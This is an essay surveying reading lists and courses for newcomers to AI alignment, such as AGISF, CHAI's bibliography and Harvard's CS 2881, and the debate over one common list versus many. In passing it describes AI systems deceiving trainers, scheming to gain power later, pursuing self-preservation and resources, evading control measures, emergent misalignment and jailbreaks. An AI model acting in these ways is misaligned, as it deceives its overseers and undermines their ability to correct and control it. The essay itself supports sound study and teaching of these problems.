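# Reading lists for newcomers to AI alignment

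## What alignment reading lists are and how many there are

AI alignment is the field of research on making advanced AI systems do what people want. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, though many people use the two names interchangeably. A reading list for the field can be any curated set of texts, talks or courses that introduces someone to it, from a page of links to a semester of lectures.

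Newcomers depend on these lists because much of the literature is outside journals and books. Around 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley, compiled an *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, which groups its entries under headings such as published articles, unpublished articles and blog posts. CHAI gave its top priority rating to both an unpublished paper on logical induction (how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical claims) and a blog post by the researcher Paul Christiano. A student who searched only journals would have missed both. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much alignment writing appears, the user Zak_H asked for a list mostly of peer-reviewed articles and preprints, to cite more of this work in papers. The one reply recommended the readings of an online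 course.

For years, AI alignment had no standard textbook. AI governance, the neighbouring field that deals with policy and institutions, was in much the same position. In a comment on the 2021 post *List of AI safety courses and resources*, by del Castillo, Leong and Woods, the researcher Michael Aird said he knew of no canonical textbook or online course on AI governance, and thought that well-structured reading lists could partly replace a textbook. People had been compiling alignment reading lists for at least a decade when Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* came out in 2024.

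### The kinds of list

One of the oldest reading lists that people still link to began as a recruitment aid. In November 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) announced a study guide by Nate Soares for people who wanted to understand its research. It replaced a page of recommended courses by Louie Helm. *A Guide to MIRI's Research* starts with set theory, computability, logic and probability, then splits into research topics, each with a sequence of readings. Under decision theory, for example, it lists an overview paper, a series of blog posts in case the paper moves too quickly, and then more technical pieces on a theory that MIRI's circle had developed. Soares told readers not to treat the guide as linear and to drop any textbook they disliked. The guide covers one institute's agenda and served as a general introduction mainly because so little else existed.

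A self-study syllabus has a wider aim. *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) was written for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, and is meant for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science. It covers ten subjects, including machine learning, statistics, game theory and formal logic, and lists at least nineteen textbooks (own count, one for each book under a "Textbooks" heading), usually with the chapters to read. For reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by trial and error from a reward signal, the student reads chapters 1 to 6 and 8 of Sutton and Barto. Four research agendas on safety itself appear much later, in the advice on choosing a PhD problem. Completing the whole syllabus would take years, most of them spent on the background to alignment.

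80,000 Hours' later list, *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025), is very different from its earlier one. It is for people who feel overwhelmed, and it opens with essays and forecasts such as *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*. Another version, *10 essential resources for understanding advanced AI and its risks*, links to six further lists by topic.

CHAI aimed for coverage in its bibliography, which has fourteen categories ranging from mathematical background through corrigibility (designing systems that do not resist correction or shutdown) to moral theory. The cybersecurity category had no entries yet in the early copy. Every entry has a priority from 1 to 5, and readers can set a threshold that hides the less important ones. Without these ratings, a beginner would have to guess which of several hundred pages to open first.

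Personal pages tend to be shorter. *Introductory resources on AI safety research* (Krakovna, 2017) is a list on the blog of Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. She chose the items for relevance or brevity and did not mean the list to be comprehensive. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, has the same list dated February 2016, presumably the date of an earlier edition, since the text includes papers from 2017. In this version Krakovna recommends 36 items (own count, excluding links to whole collections): ten to motivate the reader, eight technical overviews and eighteen pieces of technical work. She left out interpretability, adversarial examples and some other topics because she considered them less neglected, and referred readers to CHAI for those.

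A curriculum is a reading list organized into weeks or units, usually with discussion sessions. The best known is AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), which Ngo compiled. Its February 2023 edition consisted of eight weeks of readings and a final project. Everyone was expected to do the core readings, but participants who already knew one could replace it with an optional further reading. Other people have adapted the curriculum. One *Technical AI Safety Reading List* states at the top that it is adapted from the Cambridge version of AGISF and gives "all credit" to the group there. A derived list like this increases the number of lists, but it is weak evidence that a second curator reviewed the literature and independently made the same choices.

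University courses came later. By May 2026, the *Self-study* page of AISafety.com, a website for people entering the field, included two: Boaz Barak's graduate course at Harvard, CS 2881, which covers topics such as jailbreaks and interpretability, and Stanford's *Introduction to AI Safety*.

Student groups also write their own syllabuses or pass on shared ones. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is the spring curriculum for an eight-week reading group. It starts with an introduction to machine learning, moves on to alignment problems and then policy, and requires no work outside the weekly meeting. A student initiative founded at Wisconsin in spring 2023 offered one course on alignment and another on governance. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Foundational concepts to understand AI* (2023) recommended both as free online curricula and noted that the first session of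 each includes a video on how ChatGPT works.

Some lists that look introductory were not made for beginners. The *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum* comes from MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, and is for scholars who should already have completed the alignment course that grew out of AGISF. The *AI Futurism Reading List* comes from a reading group for fellows at Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation, and its compiler calls the selection opinionated and weighted towards topics Redwood works on. Both lists are public and turn up in searches, so a beginner can easily find one of them first.

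### How directories arose

The early curators relied on one another. Krakovna linked to CHAI's bibliography and to an "AI Safety Syllabus". 80,000 Hours added a note to Leike's page recommending CHAI's list as more comprehensive and up to date, and Leike's acknowledgements thank Krakovna for contributions and comments. These cross-links were enough while there were few lists. As the number grew, people began to compile directories, which list reading lists and courses instead of individual texts.

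Nonlinear, then a new alignment organisation, compiled a reading list for its own staff. In September 2021 del Castillo and colleagues published the spreadsheet, thinking it might help aspiring safety researchers, and asked readers to report anything missing. Noting that there were "a lot of courses and reading lists out there", they recommended Ngo's curriculum to newcomers because it was shorter, more structured and broader than most of the alternatives. Woods reposted the spreadsheet in October 2022 and also recommended a course by Hendrycks on machine-learning safety, which people could start at any time because it had no cohorts.

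Aird's comment under the 2021 post is itself a directory of reading lists. Aird had looked for lists on AI governance and was surprised to find so many. The collection has eighteen entries (own count, stopping where it turns to research agendas), roughly in order of how useful Aird guessed each would be to someone from the effective altruism community who wanted to learn the subject. Aird then suggested that a research agenda can also serve as a reading list if the reader follows up its citations, and named more than a dozen agendas. On that view, the category has no clear boundary, and any total depends on what the person counting includes.

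Linda Linsefors maintains "Lots of Links", a broader page that came out of the organisation AI Safety Support, and last updated it in December 2024. It has sections for communities, training programmes, career advice, research agendas, books, podcasts, funders and housing. Linsefors intends it for looking up something specific, and advises newcomers who don't know where to start to contact AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group that offers guidance calls, or to look only at the highlighted links. The part on study materials has twelve courses, guides and reading lists on AI safety (own count, leaving out a course that teaches only machine learning and a list of policy degrees).

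*AI Safety Training*, a site JJ Hepburn announced in January 2023, is a database of programmes, conferences and other events, with a focus on dates and deadlines. It also has a self-study section for people who don't want to wait for the next programme to start.

AISafety.com followed in May 2024. Elverlin (2024), in *AISafety.com*, introduced the site as "a list-of-lists", made in response to people who said they had trouble finding the right resources. Volunteers did much of the work on a very small budget. Elverlin credits the lists of communities, events and funders to earlier projects by Alignment Ecosystem Development, and the job listings to 80,000 Hours. After the redesign described in *New homepage for AI safety resources*, the site had ten resource pages. One covered self-study, and the others included communities, funders, advisors, a map of the field and a guide for donors.

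Discussion forums group reading lists under tags. The Effective Altruism Forum's tag *AI safety resources and materials* contains new and old lists and much other material, including question threads and a study of what field-building programmes achieve. LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers post, has the tag *AI Alignment Intro Materials* for readers who already believe AI risk is a problem and want to build their skills, and a separate tag for material aimed at the public.

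These pages often link to other directories, so a newcomer can follow several links without opening a text about alignment. Linsefors links to AISafety.com's courses, Nonlinear's spreadsheet and a list of university courses on the website Pablo's Miscellany. Aird also links to Pablo's Miscellany. The question-and-answer site AISafety.info has a long list of introductions, headed by a few top recommendations, and its page *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* refers readers to AISafety.com for curricula and reading lists. AISafety.com, at its launch, embedded a reading guide from AISafety.info.

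### How many there are

Nobody keeps a full count of alignment reading lists. The best single source is AISafety.com, whose *Self-study* page had 24 entries in a copy from May 2026 (own count, one for each titled item). Each entry has a short description, a creator and at least one category. Fifteen are tagged as technical alignment, seven as introductory, four as governance and two as strategy. These add up to 28 because four entries have two tags.

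| Category on the *Self-study* page, May 2026 | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | 15 | CHAI's bibliography, Krakovna's page, the Harvard course |
| Introductory | 7 | Google DeepMind's short course, the Stanford course |
| Governance | 4 | AI Safety Atlas, Deep Dive |
| Strategy | 2 | AGI Strategy, Economics of Transformative AI |

The entries vary widely in length and difficulty. Google DeepMind's short course takes 75 minutes. Apart Research, a safety research organisation, offers a twenty-day reading challenge that includes science fiction, and the Center for AI Safety offers a PhD-level survey course. Another list is heavy on mathematics and covers a single research agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's. For a beginner, the relevant number is probably closer to the seven introductory entries than to 24. One of those seven is a course on existential risk in general, whose core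 reading is mostly Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

The 24 entries come from 20 creators or partnerships. BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that took over AGISF in 2022, has four of the entries. The AGISF alignment curriculum has no entry of its own in this copy, although the MATS curriculum, which presupposes it, does.

There are at least fifty reading lists on AI alignment and governance together (own count, matching entries by title and author and treating editions of one curriculum as one list). Linsefors's page has twelve study resources and AISafety.com has 24, with six appearing on both, which makes thirty distinct lists. Aird's directory has eighteen and adds sixteen more, since Ngo's curriculum and Allan Dafoe's reading guide on the global politics of AI are already on Linsefors's page. Leike's syllabus, 80,000 Hours' eleven readings, the MIT curriculum and Redwood's list are in none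 of the three directories and bring the total to fifty. Some of Aird's entries, such as a newsletter database, are only loosely reading lists, and some of the fifty are no longer maintained. But none of the directories is meant to be complete, and lists from student groups alone could bring the total well above fifty.

The number of lists has still clearly grown. Four of the lists described above, those of Soares, Leike, CHAI and Krakovna, date from before 2018, and their compilers could mention most of the others in a line or two. By 2021, Aird could find eighteen on governance alone. Part of the later increase must come from people looking harder, because compiling a directory uncovers lists that had been in private documents. But this probably doesn't account for most of it, because many of the entries on AISafety.com's page come from organisations that did not exist in 2017.

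People who know these lists well disagree about whether to send all newcomers to one common list or encourage them to choose among many. Del Castillo and colleagues reviewed the available options and recommended starting with one curriculum. In *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about*, a post last updated in February 2023, the writer Akash called the same curriculum the most common starting point and a decent one. But Akash worried that a popular curriculum might lead everyone to think in the same ways, and often advised people to spend a few weeks on alternatives.

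## The case for one common starting list

A newcomer who finds fifty reading lists has to pick one before knowing enough to tell which are good. Someone who has never heard of corrigibility cannot judge whether a list includes too much on it, and will probably choose by length, by the compiler's reputation or by whatever came up first in a search. With a common list, someone who knows the literature makes that choice for them.

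The other arguments concern the benefits of many people reading the same things. Readers learn the same names for the same problems, so they can talk to one another and to researchers without first defining their terms. The organisers of a later programme can state what applicants should already know and start from there. Upkeep should also be easier, because the hours that dozens of curators would spend revising their own pages can go into one list, and its many users will notice mistakes. For most of these benefits, the list only has to be good, not the best possible. A shared vocabulary is useful even if another curator would have picked better terms, and a programme can build on a course that its staff consider only adequate.

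AGISF is the closest the field has come to such a default, so most of the evidence comes from its history.

### How AGISF began

The curriculum grew out of an informal reading group in Cambridge, England, that discussed technical papers on AI safety. Many people wanted to join, but newcomers could not follow the discussion and soon stopped coming, and attendance stayed low. Meanwhile, the experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts. Dewi Erwan, who later co-founded BlueDot Impact, noticed the problem and began work on a curriculum with Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge. One of the organisers remembers that they intended it only as an onboarding course for the reading group.

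In 2020, people who asked how to learn about alignment were usually told either to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. Beginners reading the forum had no good way to tell an important post from a half-formed idea, and had to build a picture of the whole field alone. Talking to researchers took up the researchers' time with basic explanations. It also favoured confident people, since many beginners are afraid of looking foolish in front of an expert or doubt that they deserve the expert's time. A public curriculum helps with the drawbacks of both approaches, and those of the second get less attention than they should.

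Erwan tried the course with a couple of groups in Cambridge and was planning a larger round there when the pandemic began. He opened applications online instead, and 230 people from around the world applied. By late 2021 a round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. The organising team then left Cambridge Effective Altruism, the local group that had hosted the course, and set up BlueDot Impact. For its February 2023 round, BlueDot Impact asked participants for around four hours a week. It mainly wanted people who could go into technical alignment research, but expected a quarter to a half of participants to have other backgrounds.

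Some people already in the field had doubted that it needed a course. They had taught themselves from the original posts and papers, and thought anyone serious could do the same. The organisers agreed that a person willing to work through all that material alone would plausibly become a good researcher. But they thought even such a person would lose a lot of time assembling a syllabus, and might miss some of the most important texts. They also expected the field to eventually need more people than self-teaching would produce. The organisers seem right about time and numbers, but this doesn't settle whether people learn something from sorting through a messy literature that they wouldn't learn from a ready-made syllabus.

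### What Ngo assigned

The full text of the 2022 edition is still online, marked as an archive copy. Ngo gave each week one main question and four to six core readings, each with an estimated reading time. He assigned only the relevant parts of longer works, such as six pages of a paper on the intelligence explosion or two sections of his own *AGI safety from first principles*. He often chose a blog post about a machine-learning paper over the paper itself. Participants spent about two hours a week on the readings and one exercise, then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six people with similar prior knowledge. They needed to know some basic statistics and mathematical notation but no machine learning.

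The table gives the sequence. The questions are paraphrases, and the minutes are own sums of Ngo's estimates for the core readings.

| Week | Main question | Core reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | How does machine learning work? | 130 min |
| 1 | What is artificial general intelligence, and is machine learning heading towards it? | 75 min |
| 2 | Why might AI systems end up with goals that people don't want them to have? | 90 min |
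| 3 | How could that cause a catastrophe, and what kinds of solution are there? | 100 min |
| 4 | How can AI systems learn from human examples and feedback? | 70 min, plus one full paper |
| 5 | How can people supervise work that is too hard for them to check directly? | 110 min |
| 6 | What is going on inside a neural network? | 95 min |
| 7 | What do theory and governance contribute, and how does someone start a career? | 105–110 min |

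Weeks 1 to 7 take a little under eleven hours, excluding the full paper in week 4, while Leike's syllabus would take years.

The first half of the course is about why alignment might be a problem. In week 1, participants read Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using a lot of computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human design. A piece by Jacob Steinhardt adds that larger machine-learning systems tend to develop new behaviours that are hard to predict. Together they suggest that people could build a very capable system without understanding how it thinks.

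Week 2 introduces the terms that the rest of the course depends on. Reward misspecification, also known as outer misalignment, means that designers write down a reward that does not capture what they want. A reinforcement learning agent then finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. Goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment, can occur even if the reward is right. The agent learns some other goal that correlated with the reward during training, and pursues it when circumstances change. The next reading is a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. The order matters because Bostrom's argument is more worrying to a reader who has just seen two ways an AI system could acquire the wrong goal.

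In week 3 the participants read several accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to disaster, including a sudden intelligence explosion, two scenarios by Paul Christiano that don't depend on one, and an argument by Steinhardt that systems might deceive people during training. The week ends with a talk in which Christiano maps the kinds of work that could make AI go well. Ngo uses two branches of this map to organise the next two weeks.

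Week 4 covers the branch that Christiano calls "learn from teacher". This includes behavioural cloning, where a system imitates human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's evaluations of a system's behaviour determine its rewards. The week's last reading argues that these methods probably won't be enough, because it is too hard to infer people's values from their behaviour. Week 5 therefore moves to "build a better teacher", which includes iterated amplification, where a difficult task is broken into parts that people can check, and debate, where AI systems argue and a human judges. The core readings include a report on problems that arose when people tried the debate procedure, and participants play a simple version of debate in the discussion session.

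Week 6 covered interpretability, the attempt to understand how neural networks work internally. Week 7 combined agent foundations (mathematical theory about agents that are part of the world they act in, mostly from MIRI) with governance and careers. Each participant then had four weeks to complete a project of at least ten hours, such as replicating a paper, summarising a reading or looking for new failures in a language model.

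CHAI's priority ratings help a beginner decide what to read first, but a ranked bibliography can't show why one reading should follow another. Ngo's curriculum does both, and the reason is often a weakness in the previous reading.

### Alignment 201

Ngo compiled a second curriculum, Alignment 201, to prepare people who had finished the introductory course to follow current research discussions. He assumed they had taken courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning, and added that most people who intended to work on alignment should get considerably more practical experience before reading all of it.

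Everyone spends the first five weeks on the same material, which goes further into the alignment problem, supervision by breaking down tasks, misgeneralization and interpretability, and ends with a week on "reasoning about reasoning". The reader then picks one of three tracks for two weeks: eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report information it has even if people can't check it), agent foundations, or the science of deep learning. The last two weeks are for a literature review or a project proposal. BlueDot Impact's *Alignment 201* page has the same outline, with the three tracks as separate units.

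In summer 2023, MATS put its incoming scholars through Alignment 201 in four discussion sessions, to give them enough common ground to follow one another's research and visiting speakers' talks. Attendance was patchy. MATS thought this was probably because many mentors had set their own readings, and some had told scholars to give Alignment 201 a lower priority. For the next cohort, MATS replaced it with a custom curriculum, citing feedback from scholars and a lack of time.

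The case for a common list is weaker once people have chosen a research area, because a mentor in that area can usually pick more useful readings than a general curator can. Even so, MATS kept the introductory course as its baseline, and the *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum*, which replaced Alignment 201, builds on that course.

### How AGISF became the default

MATS had treated AGISF this way almost from the start. In 2022, when recruiting for its second round, it described its ideal applicant as someone with an understanding of alignment research "equivalent to having completed" the Cambridge course. MATS (2025) set the same standard for that summer's programme, by which time the course was called the AI Safety Fundamentals Alignment Course. MATS also expected accepted scholars who had not taken the course to do so before the training phase.

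The word "equivalent" meant that applicants who had learned the same things elsewhere could also meet the standard, so the course served as a benchmark even for people who had never taken it. Without a well-known course to point to, MATS would have had to list the concepts and hope that applicants understood each one in the same way.

Curators of other lists also sent beginners to AGISF. Nonlinear recommended it over most of the alternatives and noted that people could register for the next round or read through the list on their own.

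Student groups ran the curriculum themselves. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a weekly paper-reading group of about fifteen Harvard and MIT students grew into two large organisations within three months. Sam Marks organised one of their main activities, an introductory fellowship based on AGISF. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* explains how the two groups changed the curriculum, with a good deal of help from Ngo. Participants did all the readings during the meetings, alternating between silent reading and discussion, partly because the organisers suspected people had been rushing through the take-home readings just before each session. To make this work, the organisers lengthened the meetings from an hour and a half to two hours and shortened the readings. They also dropped the projects, governance and one technical topic. AGISF put the adaptation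 on its own website, and the organisers recommended it to other groups that meet in person.

In autumn 2025 a Toronto student fellowship used BlueDot's alignment curriculum with hardly any changes. TAISI notes at the top of its syllabus that it is "(almost) a copy", reproduced for ease of access, and that BlueDot does not run the fellowship. The eight weeks start with language models and an introduction to alignment, then cover human feedback, oversight, robustness and interpretability, and end with technical governance and ways of contributing. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, whose compilers credit the Cambridge group, shares some exercises with Ngo's 2022 edition. In one of them, students imagine using human feedback to train an AI to build a castle in Minecraft and say what would go wrong.

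The shared vocabulary has lasted even where the readings have changed. MIT AI Alignment wrote its own curriculum for spring 2026 but still calls it "AI Safety Fundamentals". It has one unit on outer alignment and another on inner alignment. AGISF did not invent that distinction, and Ngo's 2022 edition emphasizes the newer terms more. But a student from the MIT group and someone who took the Cambridge course four years earlier could talk and roughly understand each other.

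All this copying is probably weaker evidence of the curriculum's quality than it seems. AGISF was free and public, and came with exercises and discussion prompts. A student with exams to take and a reading group to run next month would be tempted to copy it even if several of the readings were mediocre. The copies are good evidence, though, that organisers save a great deal of work when a complete course already exists.

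That saving can distort what groups do, because a ready-made course for beginners makes it easy to keep teaching beginners. The Harvard and MIT organisers later counted an excessive focus on introductory programmes among their mistakes, because it had led them to do less machine-learning engineering and run fewer advanced reading groups.

Copying also weakens the argument about upkeep, because a common list keeps maintenance in one place only as long as people link to it. When Ngo revised his document, every reader who followed the link could see the new version, but a group with its own copy has to make the change again. Marks had written a guide for facilitators at Harvard and MIT, and it already belonged to an outdated version by the time the two groups published their adaptation.

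### One book instead of a list

Some people would go further and have newcomers begin with a single book. Lens Academy, an organisation that teaches AI safety online, did this in a six-week introductory course in 2026. The course used *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Soares also compiled MIRI's study guide, a very different introduction that starts with set theory.

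In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant had expected the usual mix of papers, posts and videos and wondered whether one book would feel restrictive, but came to think it an excellent choice. Each week's discussion built on earlier chapters, everyone in the group had read the same thing, and the arguments formed one coherent picture. The participant concluded that for newcomers "depth often matters more than breadth".

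The argument about shared vocabulary is stronger for a single book. People who have read thirty texts by different authors may still use a term in several ways, because the authors do. Readers of one book share its definitions, its examples and the order in which its claims build on each other. When they disagree, they can consult the same passage.

But this is one participant's enthusiastic report, and the book was only part of what they liked. After each reading, participants wrote down everything they could remember before looking back at the text, then noted what had confused them and which claims they doubted, and only then answered questions about the argument. They also had an AI tutor, a weekly discussion and a partner who checked that they had done the reading. A course could do all of this with a set of articles, so the account doesn't show how much using a single book contributed.

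Lens Academy's founder, replying in the comments, was more cautious than the participant, and the organisation's other courses still consist of dozens of disconnected resources. The founder was "pretty happy" with the book so far and thought it made a relatively compelling introductory case for the risk of AI takeover, but said it "isn't perfect". The course would probably gain some other resources, particularly on the AI safety field and what people can do next. For copyright reasons, Lens Academy could not put the book on its own platform, so participants had to switch between the two. If the founder's plans go ahead, the course will have a short curriculum with the book as its core reading.

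### Whose judgement the newcomer gets

A default list saves newcomers from choosing, but it gives them all the same person's choices. In AGISF, those choices were Ngo's. Of the 35 core readings in weeks 1 to 7 of the 2022 edition, Ngo wrote four and Christiano wrote or co-wrote at least six (own count by the names listed, treating two extracts from one work as two readings and a choice of three posts as one). Weeks 4 and 5 also follow Christiano's map of the field. Ngo had good reasons to rely on Christiano, who had done much of the work on learning from human feedback and on supervising difficult tasks. But a researcher at MIRI would have drawn a different map, and a beginner has no way of knowing that.

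A small change to such a widely used list can have a large effect. In late 2021 Ngo moved a post called *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* from the core readings of week 2 to the optional ones. A former participant objected that the remaining core readings assumed advanced AI would have large-scale goals. This person had first come across the possibility that it might not in an AGISF reading. Ngo agreed that participants should think about the question, and added part of a report by Joe Carlsmith to the core. In the 2022 edition Carlsmith's report is optional again and the core includes a newer paper by Ngo, but one of the discussion prompts is still about when it is useful to say that a chess program has the goal of winning.

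Defenders of a common list can cite the same episode, in which one comment improved the readings for everyone in the next round. That would not have happened if those people had been spread over fifty lists. Newcomers who choose their own list still rely on the judgement of whoever compiled it, and fewer people will have checked that list. The AGISF organisers never expected everyone to agree on a curriculum, but they thought a public one would at least give people something definite to criticise, and that the criticism would itself contribute to the field.

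A good curator can also include disagreement. In week 1 Ngo asked participants for the most plausible reasons why people might never build AGI that transforms the world. He noted that researchers disagree about how relevant agent foundations is to systems based on deep learning. In Alignment 201 he warned readers not to assume any consensus about which research directions are useful, and encouraged them to form their own views on whether a technique would scale to AGI. These are sincere attempts to help readers think for themselves, but some of the sharpest disagreement is in the optional part of the introductory course. Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin: a list of lethalities*, a very pessimistic assessment, and Christiano's reply to it are both further readings in week 3, so a participant who had time only for the core would have missed them.

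The objection is more serious for the single book, because it gives newcomers an argument for one conclusion. Lens Academy asks its participants which claims they doubt, and they continued to debate the book between sessions. But people new to a subject need to read good opposing arguments before they can doubt effectively, and the additions the founder singled out covered the field and next steps, not critics of the book. A course organiser also cannot swap out a weak chapter the way Ngo swapped a reading. The participant who wrote the account already believed that AI safety was important, so it offers no evidence of how the course affects someone undecided.

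The most convincing defence of the book seems to be that its bias is obvious. Anyone can tell from the cover what Yudkowsky and Soares think, whereas a beginner would need to know the field quite well to notice how much of AGISF follows Christiano. A course that paired the book with one of its serious critics would keep most of the benefit of a shared text, though it would add a second core reading.

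## The case for many lists

Pairing a book with one of its critics works for a dispute with two sides, but alignment researchers disagree in many more ways. Some think the main danger is a model that deliberately deceives the people training it. Others doubt that anyone can align a very capable system without a mathematical theory of how agents learn. Still others prefer to study failures they can measure in current models. Textbooks in an established science can give one account of the basics because the evidence has settled most of the old disputes. The disputes about alignment are still open, so anyone who compiles a reading list takes a side on some of them, intentionally or not.

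This makes a single list risky. If its compiler has misunderstood the problem, few people will have learned the subject differently and be able to correct the error. Even the shared vocabulary could be a mistake. The *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum* has scholars discuss whether the distinction between outer and inner alignment is useful, and includes a post by the researcher Alex Turner arguing that it turns one hard problem into "two extremely hard problems".

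Readers also differ, which would be a reason for several lists even if all researchers agreed. Doctors largely agree on how the heart works, but a nursing student and a trainee surgeon still need different textbooks. Lists for different readers can cover the same ideas at different levels. But if the compilers hold different theories, their lists may contradict one another, and a beginner choosing between them is also choosing between theories without knowing it.

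### Lists for different readers

*I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023) describes a course on AI risk that a philosophy teacher ran at Queens College, City University of New York, in autumn 2023. The teacher assumed that the students would know nothing about how AI works, and that some would know little philosophy or would never have heard of effective altruism. The teacher wanted an alternative introduction "that doesn't just copy the AISF curriculum". The course combined the teacher's three fields of training: philosophy, AI safety, and the study of science and technology in society.

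The first three weeks explain what AI is, using a popular science book by Janelle Shane and videos on neural networks and ChatGPT. Later weeks include much that Ngo's 2022 edition of AGISF leaves out. Students read David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett on whether an AI system could be conscious, William MacAskill on what people owe to future generations, Sheila Jasanoff on who is responsible for the risks of an invention, and a history of the idea of human extinction. Technical alignment has only one week, near the end, with one required paper, and interpretability has none.

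Some of the central ideas are still the same. The philosophy students read about instrumental convergence in one of Bostrom's papers, and could have discussed it with someone who had taken AGISF. The teacher also planned to recommend the AISF course towards the end of the semester, in case some students wanted to go into safety research. The philosophy course would then lead those students to the common list.

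Boaz Barak had very different students in mind for CS 2881, his graduate course at Harvard. In his *Call for suggestions*, posted before the course began, he said he wanted about 80% of it to be technical and asked readers what to include. He did not intend to adapt an existing curriculum because of what he called a quirk, which was that he had never been able to teach from someone else's material and had often ended up writing a textbook instead. He also liked to learn something from every course he taught. These reasons concern the teacher and don't show that his students needed a different list. But professors can usually choose their own readings, and many will probably do so however good the common list is.

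Students taking the course described in Barak (2025), *CS 2881R*, need proofs, probability, information theory and basic machine learning, and should be able to train a small neural network. Barak assigned the papers themselves where Ngo often preferred blog posts, including five papers for the second lecture, on how companies train language models. Several lectures covered topics outside Ngo's 2022 edition: jailbreaks, preventing theft of a model's weights, content policies, the economic effects of AI, people's emotional reliance on it, and its military uses. Barak wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that he planned to concentrate on measurement and scale. He wanted students to ask whether each safety method would work better or worse as AI systems grew.

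*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching fellow, describes a course in which reading was only part of the work. The form to express interest drew 274 responses. To apply, students had to replicate a version of a result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in other ways. Those admitted later recreated one of five published results and completed a final project, while the staff enforced the reading only lightly. The teaching fellow doubted that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and could cope with rather vague instructions. That supports the idea of different courses for different people, though the teaching fellow was referring more to how the course worked than to its texts.

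In Harvard's course evaluation (2025), 34 students rated the materials 4.41 out of 5 on average, compared with a department average of 4.13. But these students had replicated a research result to get into the course, and no similar group took AGISF for comparison. One student wrote that with more than 150 pages of reading, people start skimming early.

A list made for a particular audience still reflects a viewpoint. Another student thought the main problem with CS 2881 was that it took industry's work on AI safety "as gospel" and left too little time to question the guest speakers. Barak works part-time at OpenAI, which he disclosed in the syllabus. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he called this a potential conflict of interest and said he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI. He also invited people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and other organisations,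 but many of the speakers worked for companies that build AI.

MATS wrote its strategy curriculum for people who had already started research. Alumni who assessed the summer 2023 scholars found them much better at planning a project than at explaining how it would help reduce risk. For the next cohort, MATS therefore organised weekly discussions of questions that affect which research is worth doing. The discussions covered how AGI might arise, how hard alignment is, what AI companies are doing about safety, and which government measures could help. In one exercise, the group has ten minutes to define the next level of danger in Anthropic's safety policy, imagining that the whole world will use the definition.

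A beginner could follow some of this, but much of it would make little sense without an introduction. One core reading argues that current AI systems provide almost no evidence about how to align AGI. Anyone planning experiments on current models needs to consider that argument, but someone who has never heard of those experiments has nothing to apply it to. The curriculum also gives some disagreements more prominence. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin*, which was further reading in Ngo's 2022 edition, is a core reading here, and the governance section includes a post on how regulation could increase extinction risk. Ronny Fernandez, the chief author, tried to be somewhat impartial and included a lot of material he disagreed with.

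### Lists for different theories

The replies to Barak's call for suggestions show how much researchers disagree about what to teach. A commenter from Redwood Research, who warned that this affiliation biased the recommendation, wanted a fairly large part of the course to cover scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned so that it can gain power later. Another wanted Barak to teach the fundamental obstacles to alignment, much as complexity theorists teach proofs that certain methods cannot solve a famous open problem. Others suggested agent foundations, takeoff speeds (how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it) or a list of law papers, some by the commenter who recommended them.

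The final syllabus had a lecture on scheming, with a guest from Redwood, and another on self-improving AI, with readings on takeoff. It had no lecture on agent foundations. Barak had replied that agent foundations questions were closely related to his background in complexity theory, but that he planned to keep the course "very empirical". His students could probably have handled the mathematics, so the omission seems to reflect his view of the field more than their needs.

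Redwood Research's opinionated *AI Futurism Reading List* covers ideas that people at Redwood regularly use in their work. Its four core weeks cover forecasts, how misaligned AI might take over, AI control, and governance, with less than eight hours of reading each. AI control is the study of safety measures that should still work even if a model is trying to get around them. Ngo's 2022 edition had no week on control, partly because the edition is older. The main paper on control was still recent when MATS assigned it in winter 2023–24. But Redwood also chose to give more attention to scheming. Ngo gave deception one core reading in a week about several kinds of disaster, while Redwood has readers estimate the probability of scheming themselves, first from the arguments in a long report by Carlsmith and then with everything else they know.

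The list leaves room for disagreement. Its optional readings include part of a post arguing against one of the main arguments that scheming is likely, and the compiler encourages readers to check how well the authors' predictions have held up. The extended section covers much more than most introductions, including trading with AI systems, coups carried out with AI, and who should govern space.

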